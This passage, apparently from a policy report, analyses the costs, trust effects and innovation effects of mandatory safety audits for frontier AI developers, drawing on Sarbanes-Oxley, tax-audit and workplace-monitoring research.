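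It is hard to say how much of this spending the audit caused. American law already required companies to keep effective controls before 2002, but some had neglected them. They had to catch up when section 404 took effect, and many probably counted the repairs as a cost of the audit. AI developers will have the same problem. If a company promised in its safety framework to log every use of an unreleased model, but starts doing so only when an audit approaches, the logging is a cost of the promise, unless the company would never have kept the promise without the audit. In that case, the logging is a cost of the audit, and the safety it brings is a benefit of the audit.

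Most of the executives who answered an optional question comparing costs and benefits thought the costs were greater, even though 73 per cent of respondents said that compliance had improved their company's internal controls. The executives were judging mainly from the company's side, but audits are in large part meant to help people outside it.

### Companies just above and below the line

Surveys depend on what executives remember and choose to report. The law made a better test possible by letting companies postpone compliance if their public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold, was under $75 million. A company with a float of $74 million should otherwise be much like one with a float of $76 million.

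Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this gap and a similar one for foreign companies. He found that section 404 made companies report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended, but imposed real costs and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. An early paper with the same design put average annual audit fees at $370,700 before the requirement and $882,300 after it, according to its abstract as reproduced on the blog Sequence Inc. These draft figures are only a rough guide.

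Jenny McCallen and three other accounting researchers later applied the same idea to companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they estimate that companies subject to the outside audit paid 50 per cent more in audit fees and had 25 per cent higher overheads than similar exempt companies. The difference in overheads seems too large for the audit alone to explain, since overheads include sales staff and much else. Companies with floats below $75 million have also been able to use lighter disclosure rules since 2008, which may explain part of the difference.

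They found no evidence that the audited companies produced more reliable accounts or more useful warnings about weak controls. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, reviews other research that is slightly more favourable to auditors. One of the studies covers companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned of serious control problems in advance at 34 per cent of these companies and had approved the controls at the other 66 per cent.

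GAO also examined a sample of 98 growing companies that lost their exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year of the change. Fees had risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay for a practice audit, and rose by another $47,000 the year after. GAO warns that the sample does not represent all public companies. Companies also face internal costs. One exempt biotechnology company expected that losing the exemption would double its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

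The 13 per cent is far below the 50 per cent premium in the earlier work. The two figures cover different years and companies, and the same amount of new work adds a larger percentage to a small company's bill. Both studies also had to use total fees, because auditors examine the accounts and the controls together and rarely list a separate fee for each.

### Why costs came back

The SEC's respondents expected their costs to keep falling as everyone gained experience. McCallen and her colleagues found that costs did fall in 2009 and 2010, when the difference in overheads became too small to distinguish from zero. From 2011, costs returned to about their early level.

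The likely cause was tougher oversight of the auditors. PCAOB inspectors began to look more closely at how auditors tested internal controls, so auditors did more testing and asked clients for more evidence. One audit committee member told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls at the member's company in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently. Both accounts could be true if auditors had previously done less than the standard required.

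By those figures, the hourly price rose from $300 to $375, but most of the increase in total cost came from the extra hours. An AI regulator should therefore expect its budget to be only part of the cost of oversight. When inspectors criticise an auditor for insufficient documentation, the auditor will protect itself by asking every developer for more, whether or not it improves safety.

### Small companies and exemptions

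Smaller companies bear a much heavier burden relative to their revenue. An earlier GAO study found that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. A 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites, found that internal compliance costs averaged $1 million to $1.3 million at companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, and about $1.8 million at larger companies.

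Some companies kept themselves below size thresholds to avoid disclosure and governance rules. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, examined three such thresholds, including one at $75 million, and found an unusually high number of companies just below each. Their 2022 draft shows no such excess before each threshold existed or after one of them ended. The companies mostly got below the thresholds by replacing shares with debt, without changing their operations.

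This behaviour can reveal what compliance costs. A company with a float of $78 million can get below $75 million by borrowing a few million dollars to buy back shares, but this leaves it with more debt than it would like. If companies at $78 million do this and companies at $85 million do not, complying must cost more than carrying the extra debt needed at $78 million and less than carrying the debt needed at $85 million. Ewens and colleagues look for the float at which a company is indifferent between complying and borrowing, then use earlier research on the cost of excess debt to estimate the cost of compliance in dollars. The estimate is net of any benefit the company gets from the rules, such as cheaper capital.

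They estimate that each set of rules cost companies near its threshold between 1.2 and 1.8 per cent of their market value. For the median public company, all three together cost 4.3 per cent, with a range of 2.1 to 6.3 per cent under other assumptions. The 4.3 per cent combines all present and future costs into a single sum, and it covers much more than the section 404 audit. Smaller companies bear more than their share because much of the cost is fixed.

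The method's dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of debt. *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* used the same kind of evidence and put the net cost of the outside audit at $4 million to $6 million for a company worth about $75 million. Ewens and colleagues estimate that a company worth $75 million would lose only about $0.9 million to $1.4 million from each set of rules. The high number of companies below the line shows that the cost is real, but not how large it is.

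Even so, the cost rarely determined whether a company went public. In the 2022 draft, abolishing Sarbanes-Oxley would have raised the chance that a venture-backed company went public in a given year from 0.95 to 0.96 per cent. Removing all the estimated costs would have raised it to 1.4 per cent, so those costs explain only 7.4 per cent of the decline since the years before 2000.

Congress and the SEC have responded mainly by exempting more companies. Congress made the exemption below $75 million permanent in 2010, and in 2012 it gave many newly listed companies up to five years without the outside audit. The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) then exempted certain low-revenue companies, though they still had to assess their own controls. In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring the audit only for companies with a float of at least $2 billion for two years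 in a row, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) acknowledges that lighter disclosure would save companies money but leave investors with less information.

According to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, the SEC estimates that about 81 per cent of companies filing on domestic forms would then be exempt, including those already exempt. These companies make up only 6.5 per cent of the total public float, so exempting them leaves most of investors' money under audit. This reasoning is weaker for AI. False accounts at a small company can hurt only its investors and lenders, but a small developer with a very capable model could hurt people who have no connection to it. Relief based on revenue saves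 money for the developers that audits burden most, but it may also exempt a few that are important to audit.

### A rough bill for an AI developer

The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, so this estimate is only an illustration. Eight auditors working for four months would put in about 5,400 hours. At $375 an hour, the rate implied by the audit committee member's figures, their fee would be about $2 million. If the developer's staff spent two hours for every auditor hour, at $500 an hour, their time would add $5.4 million. The total would be about $7.4 million, excluding the cost of computing power, secure access and any delay.

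This cost is about 0.015 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, and about 1.5 per cent for one with $500 million, the smallest size that Illinois covers. A larger developer would probably have more models and staff to examine, so the gap would be narrower than these figures imply, but the accounting evidence suggests it would still be wide.

If auditors stayed twice as long, the hourly costs would double to nearly $15 million. The larger developer could easily afford that, but the 21,600 staff hours might well be a burden, particularly if most of them had to come from a dozen people who understand its training systems.

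### Too few auditors

The hourly rate would also rise if every developer wanted more auditing at once. Accounting had a similar surge in demand after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Accounting Today's *Audit fee increases don't lead to better audit quality, says study* reports that fees rose most at the smaller companies subject to section 404(b), by an average of 107.8 per cent, compared with 86.4 per cent at the largest. Some of this paid for extra work. But the University of Kansas' *Sarbanes-Oxley increased audit costs even for firms not under the regulation* describes an immediate jump in demand for auditors, and reports that the same researchers found fees also rose at companies too small to need the new audit.

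The magazine CFO reported another analysis of company filings. Total audit and related fees at companies that had to comply rose from $5.1 billion in the year before compliance to $8.5 billion in the second year of compliance. At exempt companies, they rose about 17 per cent between 2003 and 2005, from $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion. Scarcity probably explains some of that smaller rise, though auditors may also have become more careful with all companies after the scandals.

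Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI models, whereas accounting had large firms and a steady supply of graduates. These organisations would need expertise in the science of testing, information security and corporate governance, often for a single audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that those without all these skills subcontract or form consortia, and they list rapid growth in the number of auditors among the most urgent needs.

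If forty people were qualified to lead this work and there were five developers, each developer could have a team of eight. If a law then doubled the required hours, there would not be another forty qualified people by the time it took effect. Audit firms could raise pay, but that would raise the price of every audit hour, including the hours developers already needed. Otherwise, they would have to accept less experienced staff, who would find fewer problems per hour, or recruit from the developers' own safety teams, which would take people away from making the models safer.

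Independence rules further reduce the supply of auditors, at least at first. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. This would make reports more trustworthy, but working at a developer is one of the best ways to learn where its problems might be. A regulator that wants both strict independence and deep audits may have to deepen the audits gradually over several years. Making somebody other than the developer pay would help with independence but would not by itself create more auditors.

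### The cost of waiting

For a large developer, delay could easily cost more than everything else together. Take a company that earns $50 billion a year and has a new model that would add 10 per cent, or $5 billion a year. If an audit holds up the release by two weeks, the company forgoes about $190 million of revenue:

$5 billion × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ $192 million

This is about 26 times the $7.4 million bill above. It is revenue rather than profit, and the company would save the cost of running the model for those two weeks, so its actual loss would be smaller.

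The cost of releasing a model two weeks late depends on whether its successor is also delayed. If the model would have earned $5 billion over a year on the market and its successor also comes out two weeks late, the company still earns the $5 billion, but two weeks later, which costs about $19 million at an interest rate of 10 per cent. If the successor arrives on its original date, the model has only fifty weeks on the market and the company loses about $190 million in sales.

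The loss also depends on the type of customer. A bank that plans to sign a one-year contract may sign it two weeks later. A programmer who needs some code today will use the old model or a rival's, and will not buy the same work again in a fortnight. The company loses most if customers try a rival during the delay and stay there. If customers worth 1 per cent of its existing revenue left for a year, it would lose another $500 million.

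Revenue that moves to a rival is a loss to the company but mostly a transfer for society, because customers still get a model and the rival gets paid. Society loses what users would have gained from having the better model two weeks earlier, minus any harm the wait prevented. A company's own estimate of the cost of delay will therefore tend to be too high for a regulator's purposes. If all the leading developers face the same wait, each company will also lose less revenue, because fewer customers will have a better model to switch to.

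An audit causes this kind of delay only if the release has to wait for it. The Illinois audit reviews the developer's past conduct and doesn't require a model's release to wait for the auditor to sign. Testing before release can cause a delay. The voluntary standard is 20 business days, 15 more than SecureBio agreed to for Astra. If the whole release waited those extra three weeks, the delay would cost about $290 million in revenue in this illustration. Most of that cost would disappear if the evaluators could start three weeks earlier on a nearly finished version, though they would then have to check that the final version behaved the same way.

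Repairs can be more urgent than releases. If a company discovers that users can get past a safety filter, it should be able to fix the filter that afternoon. Making the company wait a week for an auditor's approval would cost it little revenue, but users could keep getting past the filter during that week.

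## How monitoring affects trust and voluntary effort

An audit can check only some of what a company does, so a developer's safety also depends on work that nobody requires. An engineer might report a strange test result before anyone asks, or spend an extra day trying to break a safeguard that has already passed its tests. Closer checking could reduce this voluntary effort if people take it as a sign of distrust. Experiments suggest that some people react this way, but the results conflict on whether the lost effort outweighs the benefits of checking.

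### Who has to trust whom

A developer that doesn't trust its auditor to protect secrets and judge it fairly will reveal as little as it can. Its staff have to trust their employer not to punish them for being frank. The public, who can't check anything themselves, have to decide how far to trust the developer.

An audit can raise one of these kinds of trust and lower another. Suppose auditors interview thirty engineers in private, learn that managers overruled several objections to a release, and publish this. Readers have more reason to believe the auditors' next report, including any favorable findings about the company. The engineers who objected may be pleased that somebody listened, while their managers may start bringing a lawyer to every meeting with the auditors. If the company then tries to find out who talked, the engineers will trust it less and tell the auditors very little in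 next year's interviews.

A developer will probably tell an auditor more if the auditor must keep it confidential, but a secret report gives the public nothing to rely on. Illinois requires published reports, which give the public that information, but a company may volunteer less if it fears they will be used in court.

### Discipline and crowding out

In standard economic theory, closer monitoring makes people work harder because they are more likely to be caught if they don't. Frey (1993), in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, argues that it can also make people work less. Some workers have a psychological contract with their employer, an unwritten understanding about how each will treat the other. These workers see closer monitoring as a sign of distrust and respond by reducing their effort, which Frey calls crowding out.

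Monitoring therefore increases effort only if its disciplining effect is larger than the voluntary effort it crowds out. Frey expects crowding out to dominate in personal relationships and discipline to dominate in abstract ones, such as those in a competitive market. On this view, crowding out should be a minor concern when a state audits a corporation, but it might be a greater one when an embedded evaluator works beside the same ten engineers every day.

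The balance may also depend on how much monitoring there is. In a laboratory experiment with a real task, most people worked harder when monitored, but there was some evidence that monitoring above a certain threshold weakened their own motivation. If developers' staff behave the same way, a first audit could increase effort, but much more intensive auditing could reduce it. Nobody has measured where that threshold would be for an AI company.

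### The Falk and Kosfeld game

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from a game that the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006. It has two players, an agent who starts with 120 points and a principal who starts with none. The agent chooses how many points to give up, which stands for effort, and the principal receives double that number. If the agent gives up x points, the payoffs are:

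agent's payoff = 120 − x

principal's payoff = 2x

An agent who gives 20 points keeps 100, and the principal gets 40. A purely selfish agent would give nothing. Before the agent chooses, the principal can either leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Each agent said what they would give in both cases, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices with and without control.

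| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given without control | Average given under control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

A minimum of 5 points cut the average by about half, so the principal received about 26 fewer points after doubling. Stricter minimums reduced effort less, and with a minimum of 20 the average was nearly the same as with no control. A principal in this game should therefore either leave the agent free or set a minimum high enough to make up for the resentment it causes.

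The averages combine two kinds of response, which Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, separate. The direct effect is what the minimum forces people to add. The indirect effect is everything else:

indirect effect = effort under control − the larger of the minimum and effort without control

Suppose the principal sets a minimum of 10. One agent would have given nothing and now gives 10, so the direct effect is a gain of 10. Another would have given 25 and now gives 15, though the minimum didn't require her to change anything, so the indirect effect is a loss of 10. The two effects cancel, leaving the principal no better off.

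### The replications

Other economists repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 on four samples of students, and their results largely conflicted with the original. Some agents still gave less under control, but the benefits of control usually made up for the loss.

The team then tried to explain the difference by running the game with another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. This time the hidden costs of control outweighed the benefits. People objected to control more when objecting cost them nothing, which is a reason to be cautious about what executives say about audits in surveys. Even so, the response to the weakest control was much milder than Falk and Kosfeld had found. The team attributed the original result to the characteristics of its participants.

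Schnedler and Vadovic also repeated the version with a minimum of 10. They estimated a direct gain of 8.31 points and an indirect loss of 6.88, for an overall gain of 1.43, too small to distinguish from zero. About 37 per cent of agents gave less when controlled. Control therefore crowded out some voluntary giving, but they could not confirm that it left the principal worse off.

### Control that people accept

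Schnedler and Vadovic asked whether people would resent control less if they saw a good reason for it. In their model, people feel guilty if they give less than they think the other person expects. A principal who imposes a minimum of 10 may seem to expect only about 10, so an agent can give that much without feeling guilty. If the principal has another reason for the minimum, it is weaker evidence of what they expect from this particular agent.

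They tested two such reasons. In one version of the game, there was an even chance that a computer program would replace the agent and give the smallest amount allowed. The principal chose whether to impose the minimum without knowing which they faced, so the agent could see that the minimum might be aimed at the program. In the other version, the principal started with 20 points that the agent could take, and the minimum only prevented this theft.

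| Version of the game | Agents who gave less under control | Indirect effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum aimed only at the agent | 37% | −6.88 |
| Minimum also aimed at a computer program | 9% | −2.06 |
| Minimum protects the principal's points | 11% | +6.11 |

The positive figure in the last row is due to a single agent, who gave nothing when free and the maximum when controlled. Without that agent, the indirect effect is negative, though still significantly smaller than in the first version. Each version had only about 33 to 36 principals, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The published version of *Legitimacy of Control* (2011) also concludes that fewer people respond negatively to control that prevents selfishness or theft.

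An annual audit that the law requires of every large developer has both of these features, since it doesn't single out any company and is meant to protect people outside the company. A surprise inspection of one developer after a rumour looks more like the first version of the game, where the control was aimed at one agent. But the pollution inspections in Gujarat worked much better when the regulator could choose its targets, so targeted audits may find more problems while also causing more resentment. Publishing the grounds for extra inspections in advance might reduce that resentment, because a company could then see that the same rule would apply to its rivals.

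### Harder work suffers more

Giving away points is not much like testing an AI model. A field experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short jobs, came somewhat closer by using real work of varying difficulty. Workers looked at 20 pictures of lacrosse matches and typed in five pieces of information from each. They could skip a picture by declaring it unreadable. Everyone received a dollar for the first set, however well they did.

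For the second set, about half of the 693 workers kept the same terms. The employer told the others that it would check how many pictures they skipped and would not pay anyone who skipped more than eight. The check reduced the number of correct answers by 5.5 per cent.

The workers under control skipped fewer pictures, as the employer wanted, but made 16.8 per cent more errors. An employer that counted only skipped pictures would have thought the check had worked. An auditor of an AI developer who counts completed test reports could make the same mistake, because staff might file every report on time while putting less thought into the tests.

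Most of the loss came from good workers doing difficult work. Those who had spent the most time on the first set, when nobody was checking, produced 8.7 per cent less once checks began, while the others showed no significant change. Performance fell by 20.5 per cent on the hardest third of the pictures and 8.3 per cent on the middle third, but did not change significantly on the easiest. Checking reduced the number of both very poor and very good performers, which may suit a warehouse better than a research laboratory.

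The researchers chose a check that workers could easily get around by typing nonsense, to isolate the harm that control can do. They expect moderately effective control to improve performance overall in many jobs. In other field studies, monitoring reduced theft by employees, and most workers did less when an employer relaxed its monitoring. The workers in the lacrosse experiment had also just done the job without any check, so the change may have felt like an accusation. People who join a company that already has auditors may not react the same way.

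### What taxpayers do after an audit

Tax records show how people respond to real audits with large sums at stake. In *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019) compared 2,453 self-employed Americans whom the tax authority audited after they filed their 2007 returns with similar people drawn from 6,922 whom it did not audit. A year later, the audited taxpayers reported on average about 10 per cent more income than they would have without the audit. The published version of the paper gives a figure of roughly 15 per cent.

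This average conceals opposite responses among the audited taxpayers:

| Result of the audit | Reported income after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer owed more | 64% higher | 44% higher |
| No extra tax due | 15% lower | 21% lower |

Beer and colleagues suggest that a tax audit can erode taxpayers' trust and weaken their own motivation to pay if they think the audit is disproportionate. An honest taxpayer who spends weeks finding receipts, only to learn that nothing was wrong, might well feel less willing to pay the next year.

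There are other explanations, though. Auditors miss some evasion, so the group with no extra tax to pay includes people who cheated undetected and may have learned that the auditors were not very good. Others may have assumed that a second audit was unlikely so soon after the first. Laboratory researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that a bomb will not land twice in the same place.

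These explanations support different policies for AI developers. If a clean audit leaves honest companies resentful, then lighter oversight for companies with good records should help. Lighter oversight would be a bad idea if companies are instead learning what auditors can't detect, because a developer that had hidden an unsafe internal model through one audit would be more confident that it could hide the model again and would face fewer audits.

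Beer and colleagues could not randomize who was audited or what the auditors found. They matched people on income, business profits and the risk score the tax authority uses to select audits, but the groups may still have differed in ways the records don't show. The study also measured reported income, not actual income, so some of the fall could be due to cautious taxpayers learning that they had been reporting too much.

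A larger and more recent analysis, *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025), found that the type of audit matters. It used data on about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers for 2014, of whom more than 3,000 had a face-to-face audit and almost 14,000 had one by post. Some audits began before the taxpayer filed the next year's return and others afterwards.

| Type of audit | Change in tax reported afterwards |
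|---|---|
| Face to face, early | 42% higher over two years |
| Face to face, late | 21% higher |
| By post, early | 3% lower in the first year, 6% lower in the second |
| By post, late | 26% higher |

Face-to-face audits, the most intrusive kind, consistently improved compliance, and compliance fell only after early postal audits. This is evidence against intrusion as the cause of the fall. Beer and colleagues can't explain the pattern. Late postal audits were just as impersonal and had a strong positive effect, so the fall can't be only because letters are impersonal or narrow in scope.

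Some people may not have taken the postal audits seriously. In a survey of taxpayers known to have been audited, most of those examined by post said they had never had an audit. Postal audits cost $564 on average, against $6,418 for face-to-face audits. But a regulator that compared only the cost and the tax immediately recovered would overlook how each kind of audit affects what people do afterwards. A brief annual questionnaire for AI developers might have a similar weakness, since it would take up a company's time without convincing anyone there that it would reveal a serious problem.

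### From students and taxpayers to a large company

These results apply only partly to a frontier developer. A corporation can't feel insulted, and its executives take advice from lawyers and face pressure from investors when they decide whether to release a model. They will probably respond to an audit requirement mainly by weighing the chance of being caught and the consequences. Frey expects the disciplining effect of monitoring to dominate in abstract relationships like this one.

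Evidence from companies supports the same conclusion. Injuries fell at the Californian workplaces that safety inspectors visited, and the American banks that received more supervision had steadier earnings without lower profits. Both studies measured the net result, so any crowding out at those companies must have been smaller than the benefits. These improvements also matter in themselves, and a fall in injuries is harder to fake than an increase in safety reports, which a company can write without becoming any safer.

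Crowding out is more plausible inside a developer. Safety researchers often care about their work for its own sake, and much of that work is difficult and hard for an outsider to judge. In the lacrosse experiment, the losses were largest among motivated workers doing difficult tasks. If an auditor makes a researcher document forty routine tests, she may have less time and enthusiasm for an unusual test that nobody has thought to require. The size of the effect is unknown, because a well-paid researcher with a career to protect is in a very different position from someone paid a dollar to look at pictures.

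A safety researcher might also welcome the auditor. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, the person who imposes the control also profits from it, so an annoyed agent can punish them by giving less. But a safety researcher who reduces her effort to punish an auditor mostly harms the people she wants to protect. An audit could increase her effort by giving her some influence over managers who have been ignoring her. None of these experiments included an agent who wanted the control, so they can't show how common this reaction would be.

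If an employer treats every disclosure to the auditor as disloyalty, its staff will learn to keep quiet, however tactful the auditor is. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore improve interviews as much as spending more time with each engineer would. Illinois will require this protection a year before its first audits.

### The audit society

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made a broader criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). He was writing about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling it. The organisation then reshapes its records and procedures to suit the auditors. Power thought the paperwork might lose any connection with the real work, or people might start doing whatever is easiest to audit. When a scandal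 shows that audits have failed, the usual response is to demand more of them.

The Illinois audit is open to this criticism because a developer could satisfy it with excellent records of mediocre tests. More hours of the same kind of audit would produce better records. Power's argument is much weaker against an auditor who repeats the company's tests or looks inside the model, because that auditor checks the work as well as the system around it.

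The philosopher Onora O'Neill criticised the targets, league tables and detailed reporting that governments had used to try to restore trust in public services in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that these distorted professionals' work and made them answer to regulators and administrators more than to the patients or pupils they were supposed to serve. She also doubted that publishing more information would create trust, because people can publish a great deal without being honest, and readers may have no way to tell.

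O'Neill wanted what she called intelligent accountability, in which institutions have room to govern themselves and independent people with enough time and experience judge their work. An AI audit could meet this description if knowledgeable auditors used their judgement and explained their findings clearly, rather than ticking off hundreds of small requirements because each was easy to check.

The main reply to these critics is that trust without verification is hard to justify when somebody else bears the risk. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, a principal who leaves the agent free risks their own payoff. Somebody who lends money to a friend without a contract also risks their own money, and may value the friendship more. A government that skips an audit to preserve goodwill takes a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to rely on the developer's good intentions, such as a patient whose hospital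 loses power after criminals use an AI model to attack the grid.

Crowding out is still a cost under this argument, and it can be large enough to matter. Suppose a share p of developers would neglect safety without an audit, and an audit improves each of them by an amount d. It makes each of the others worse by an amount c, because their staff volunteer less. The audit improves safety overall if:

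p × d > (1 − p) × c

If the improvement d is five times the loss c, the audit is worthwhile when more than one developer in six would otherwise neglect safety. If a single negligent developer could cause a catastrophe, d is much larger than c, and auditing makes sense even if nearly all developers are conscientious. But a shallow audit that catches almost nothing makes d very small, so even mild resentment could leave everyone less safe.

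### Whether audits make the public trust AI

There is little survey evidence on public trust in audited AI. For a report published in 2023, researchers at the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. About three-quarters said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if assurance mechanisms were in place, such as monitoring for accuracy, review by an independent ethics board and a certificate of ethical practice.

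The KPMG survey is some evidence that people like the idea of independent checks, but its figure covers several mechanisms together, so it can't show what an audit would add by itself. People can also easily say in a survey that they would trust a product more if somebody checked it. It is harder to find out whether they would notice the audit, read the summary or change which product they use. KPMG also sells assurance services, so it has an interest in the answer. A better test would be to show people the same AI product with different audit reports, including bad ones, and observe whether they choose to use it.

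Even a very good audit system might not raise average trust. Suppose there are ten developers and the public correctly believes that seven are safe, without knowing which. People would give each developer a 70 per cent chance of being safe. If a perfect audit identified the seven, trust would rise to 100 per cent for them and fall to zero for the other three. The average would still be 70 per cent, but people would know whose products to avoid. Average trust would rise only if the audits made some developers safer, or if people had been too suspicious to begin with.

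More trust can also be harmful. If AI auditors miss faults as often as accounting auditors missed weak controls at companies that later corrected their accounts, persuading people to trust any audited model would leave them more exposed to unsafe ones.

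## How audit requirements affect innovation

An audit requirement can slow one kind of innovation at an AI developer and speed up another. Capability innovation lets models do more, for example through a cheaper way of training them. Product innovation turns existing models into useful tools, such as one that reads X-rays. Safety innovation produces better ways to test, understand and control models. Waiting three weeks for an outside test delays a product, but researchers can keep working on the next model. If audit paperwork takes up too much of the safety team's time, it may slow safety research without affecting capability research, which would work against the purpose of a safety law.

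Frontier AI developers do not face compulsory audits yet, so evidence about how audits affect innovation has to come from other industries. In most of those cases, something broader than an audit caused the effect on innovation.

### Where a slowdown could come from

A rough estimate for one audit is 10,800 hours of the developer's staff time, or five or six people working for a year. A company with thousands of employees can easily spare that many. But auditors will mostly ask about safety, and the people who can answer are often the ones who would otherwise be developing new safety methods.

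Delay makes an invention worth less because its owner has less time to earn money from it. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of device regulation, explains that a patent's term starts at filing, so every month of safety assessment after that shortens the period of protected sales. Under the assumptions of one economic model it describes, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at the European market by about 13 per cent. Until recently, according to the review, the claim that delay reduces device innovation rested largely on companies' own reports. An AI model loses its value when a better one comes out, often within months, so a few weeks' delay could take up a larger share of its useful life than of a device's.

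Companies may also avoid projects that are hard to explain to an auditor. Suppose researchers find a more efficient way for a model to reason, using strings of numbers that nobody can read. If the company has promised in its safety framework that staff will monitor the model's reasoning, managers may drop the idea because they could no longer show that they had kept the promise. Many safety researchers would welcome that decision, but the same caution might also stop a harmless experiment that fits none of the framework's categories.

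Some companies will try to stay under the legal threshold. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) found that the section 404 exemption gave some companies a reason to stay small. An AI developer with $600 million in revenue could avoid the Illinois audit by keeping its training runs just below 10^26 operations, which would directly hold back its capability work.

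The last worry is that fewer rivals will enter the market. Illinois exempts developers with revenue up to $500 million, so its audit requirement won't stop anyone from starting a company. But investors consider the requirements a startup will face later, and if big customers come to expect an audit report, a startup may have to buy one long before the law requires it.

### The multitask model

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) why rewarding one part of a job can damage the rest. One of their examples was paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers would spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which are harder to measure. Unlike crowding out, this can happen even if nobody resents being tested, because teachers have limited time and energy and put more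 of it into the work that is rewarded.

A stripped-down version of the model, without luck or measurement error, shows how this could happen at an AI developer. A safety team divides its effort between documented tests (a), which the auditor can count, and exploratory work (b), which the auditor can't see. The team gains r from each unit of testing. It gains m from each unit of exploration, because its members are curious and want the model to be safe. Effort also has a cost:

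cost = ½a² + ½b² + k × a × b

The last term means that doing more of one task makes the other more tiring, and k, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much. The team will add effort to each task until another unit costs as much as it gains, so a + kb = r and b + ka = m. As long as neither answer is negative, this gives:

a = (r − km) ÷ (1 − k²)

b = (m − kr) ÷ (1 − k²)

In the second formula r has a minus sign, so a larger reward for testing reduces exploration. With k = 0.5 and m = 9, the results are:

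| Reward for tests (r) | Documented tests (a) | Exploratory work (b) | Safety if both are equally useful | Safety if exploration is three times as useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 12 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| 15 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The team works harder as the reward rises, and the auditor eventually sees three times as many tests. Whether safety improves depends on how useful the lost exploration was. With these numbers, the larger reward reduces safety if a unit of exploration is worth more than twice (1 ÷ k) as much as a unit of testing.

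For a familiar risk such as the theft of model weights, following a list of known precautions may prevent most of the harm, so auditors should reward developers for doing so. Searching for unknown risks is probably worth far more when a new model may fail in ways nobody has thought of. Under a fixed safety checklist, developers get no credit for that search, and a researcher who found that one of the listed tests was useless would still have to run it. Developers would also know exactly which tests to train their models to pass.

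Illinois reduces this problem by letting each developer write its own framework, but developers then have a reason to fill their frameworks with promises that are easy to document.

Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward the one task it can measure. They also proposed giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A developer could hire compliance staff to run the required tests and leave its researchers free to explore. This would work only if the compliance staff rarely needed the researchers' help.

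### Risk-taking after Sarbanes-Oxley

*Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) provides the best-known evidence that audit rules make companies take fewer risks. It compared listed American companies with listed British and Canadian companies that had no American listing, from 1994 to 2006. After Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, the American companies spent less on capital and research than the foreign ones did. They also held more cash, and their share prices became less volatile. The results were similar for companies matched by industry and size.

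The study measured the effect of the whole law, which changed the rules for company boards as well as for internal controls. Bargeron and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by comparing how much investment fell at different kinds of company. The fall was about the same whether or not a company's board already had a majority of outside directors, so the board rules probably didn't cause it. The fall was larger at big companies and at those that did a lot of research, where the researchers expected section 404, which covers internal controls, to cost most. This is indirect evidence that the internal-control rules reduced investment, and the researchers concede that something else peculiar to the United States could explain the results. In a published response, *The chilling effect of Sarbanes-Oxley*, another scholar praised the analysis but urged caution in interpreting it.

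The timing is a more serious problem. Albuquerque and Zhu (2018), in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, re-examined the same comparison and found that the American decline began in 1999, three years before the law. The technology bubble then burst and a recession followed, so American companies had other reasons to cut back.

For their own test, the researchers followed 455 companies just above or below the $75 million threshold from 2002 to 2005. Companies above it had to comply in 2004, while those below could wait until the end of 2007. The companies that had to comply increased their total investment more than the others did. They did not hoard cash, and their share prices did not become less volatile. The researchers sorted companies by their size in 2002, before anyone knew what the threshold would be, so companies could not have chosen their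 group.

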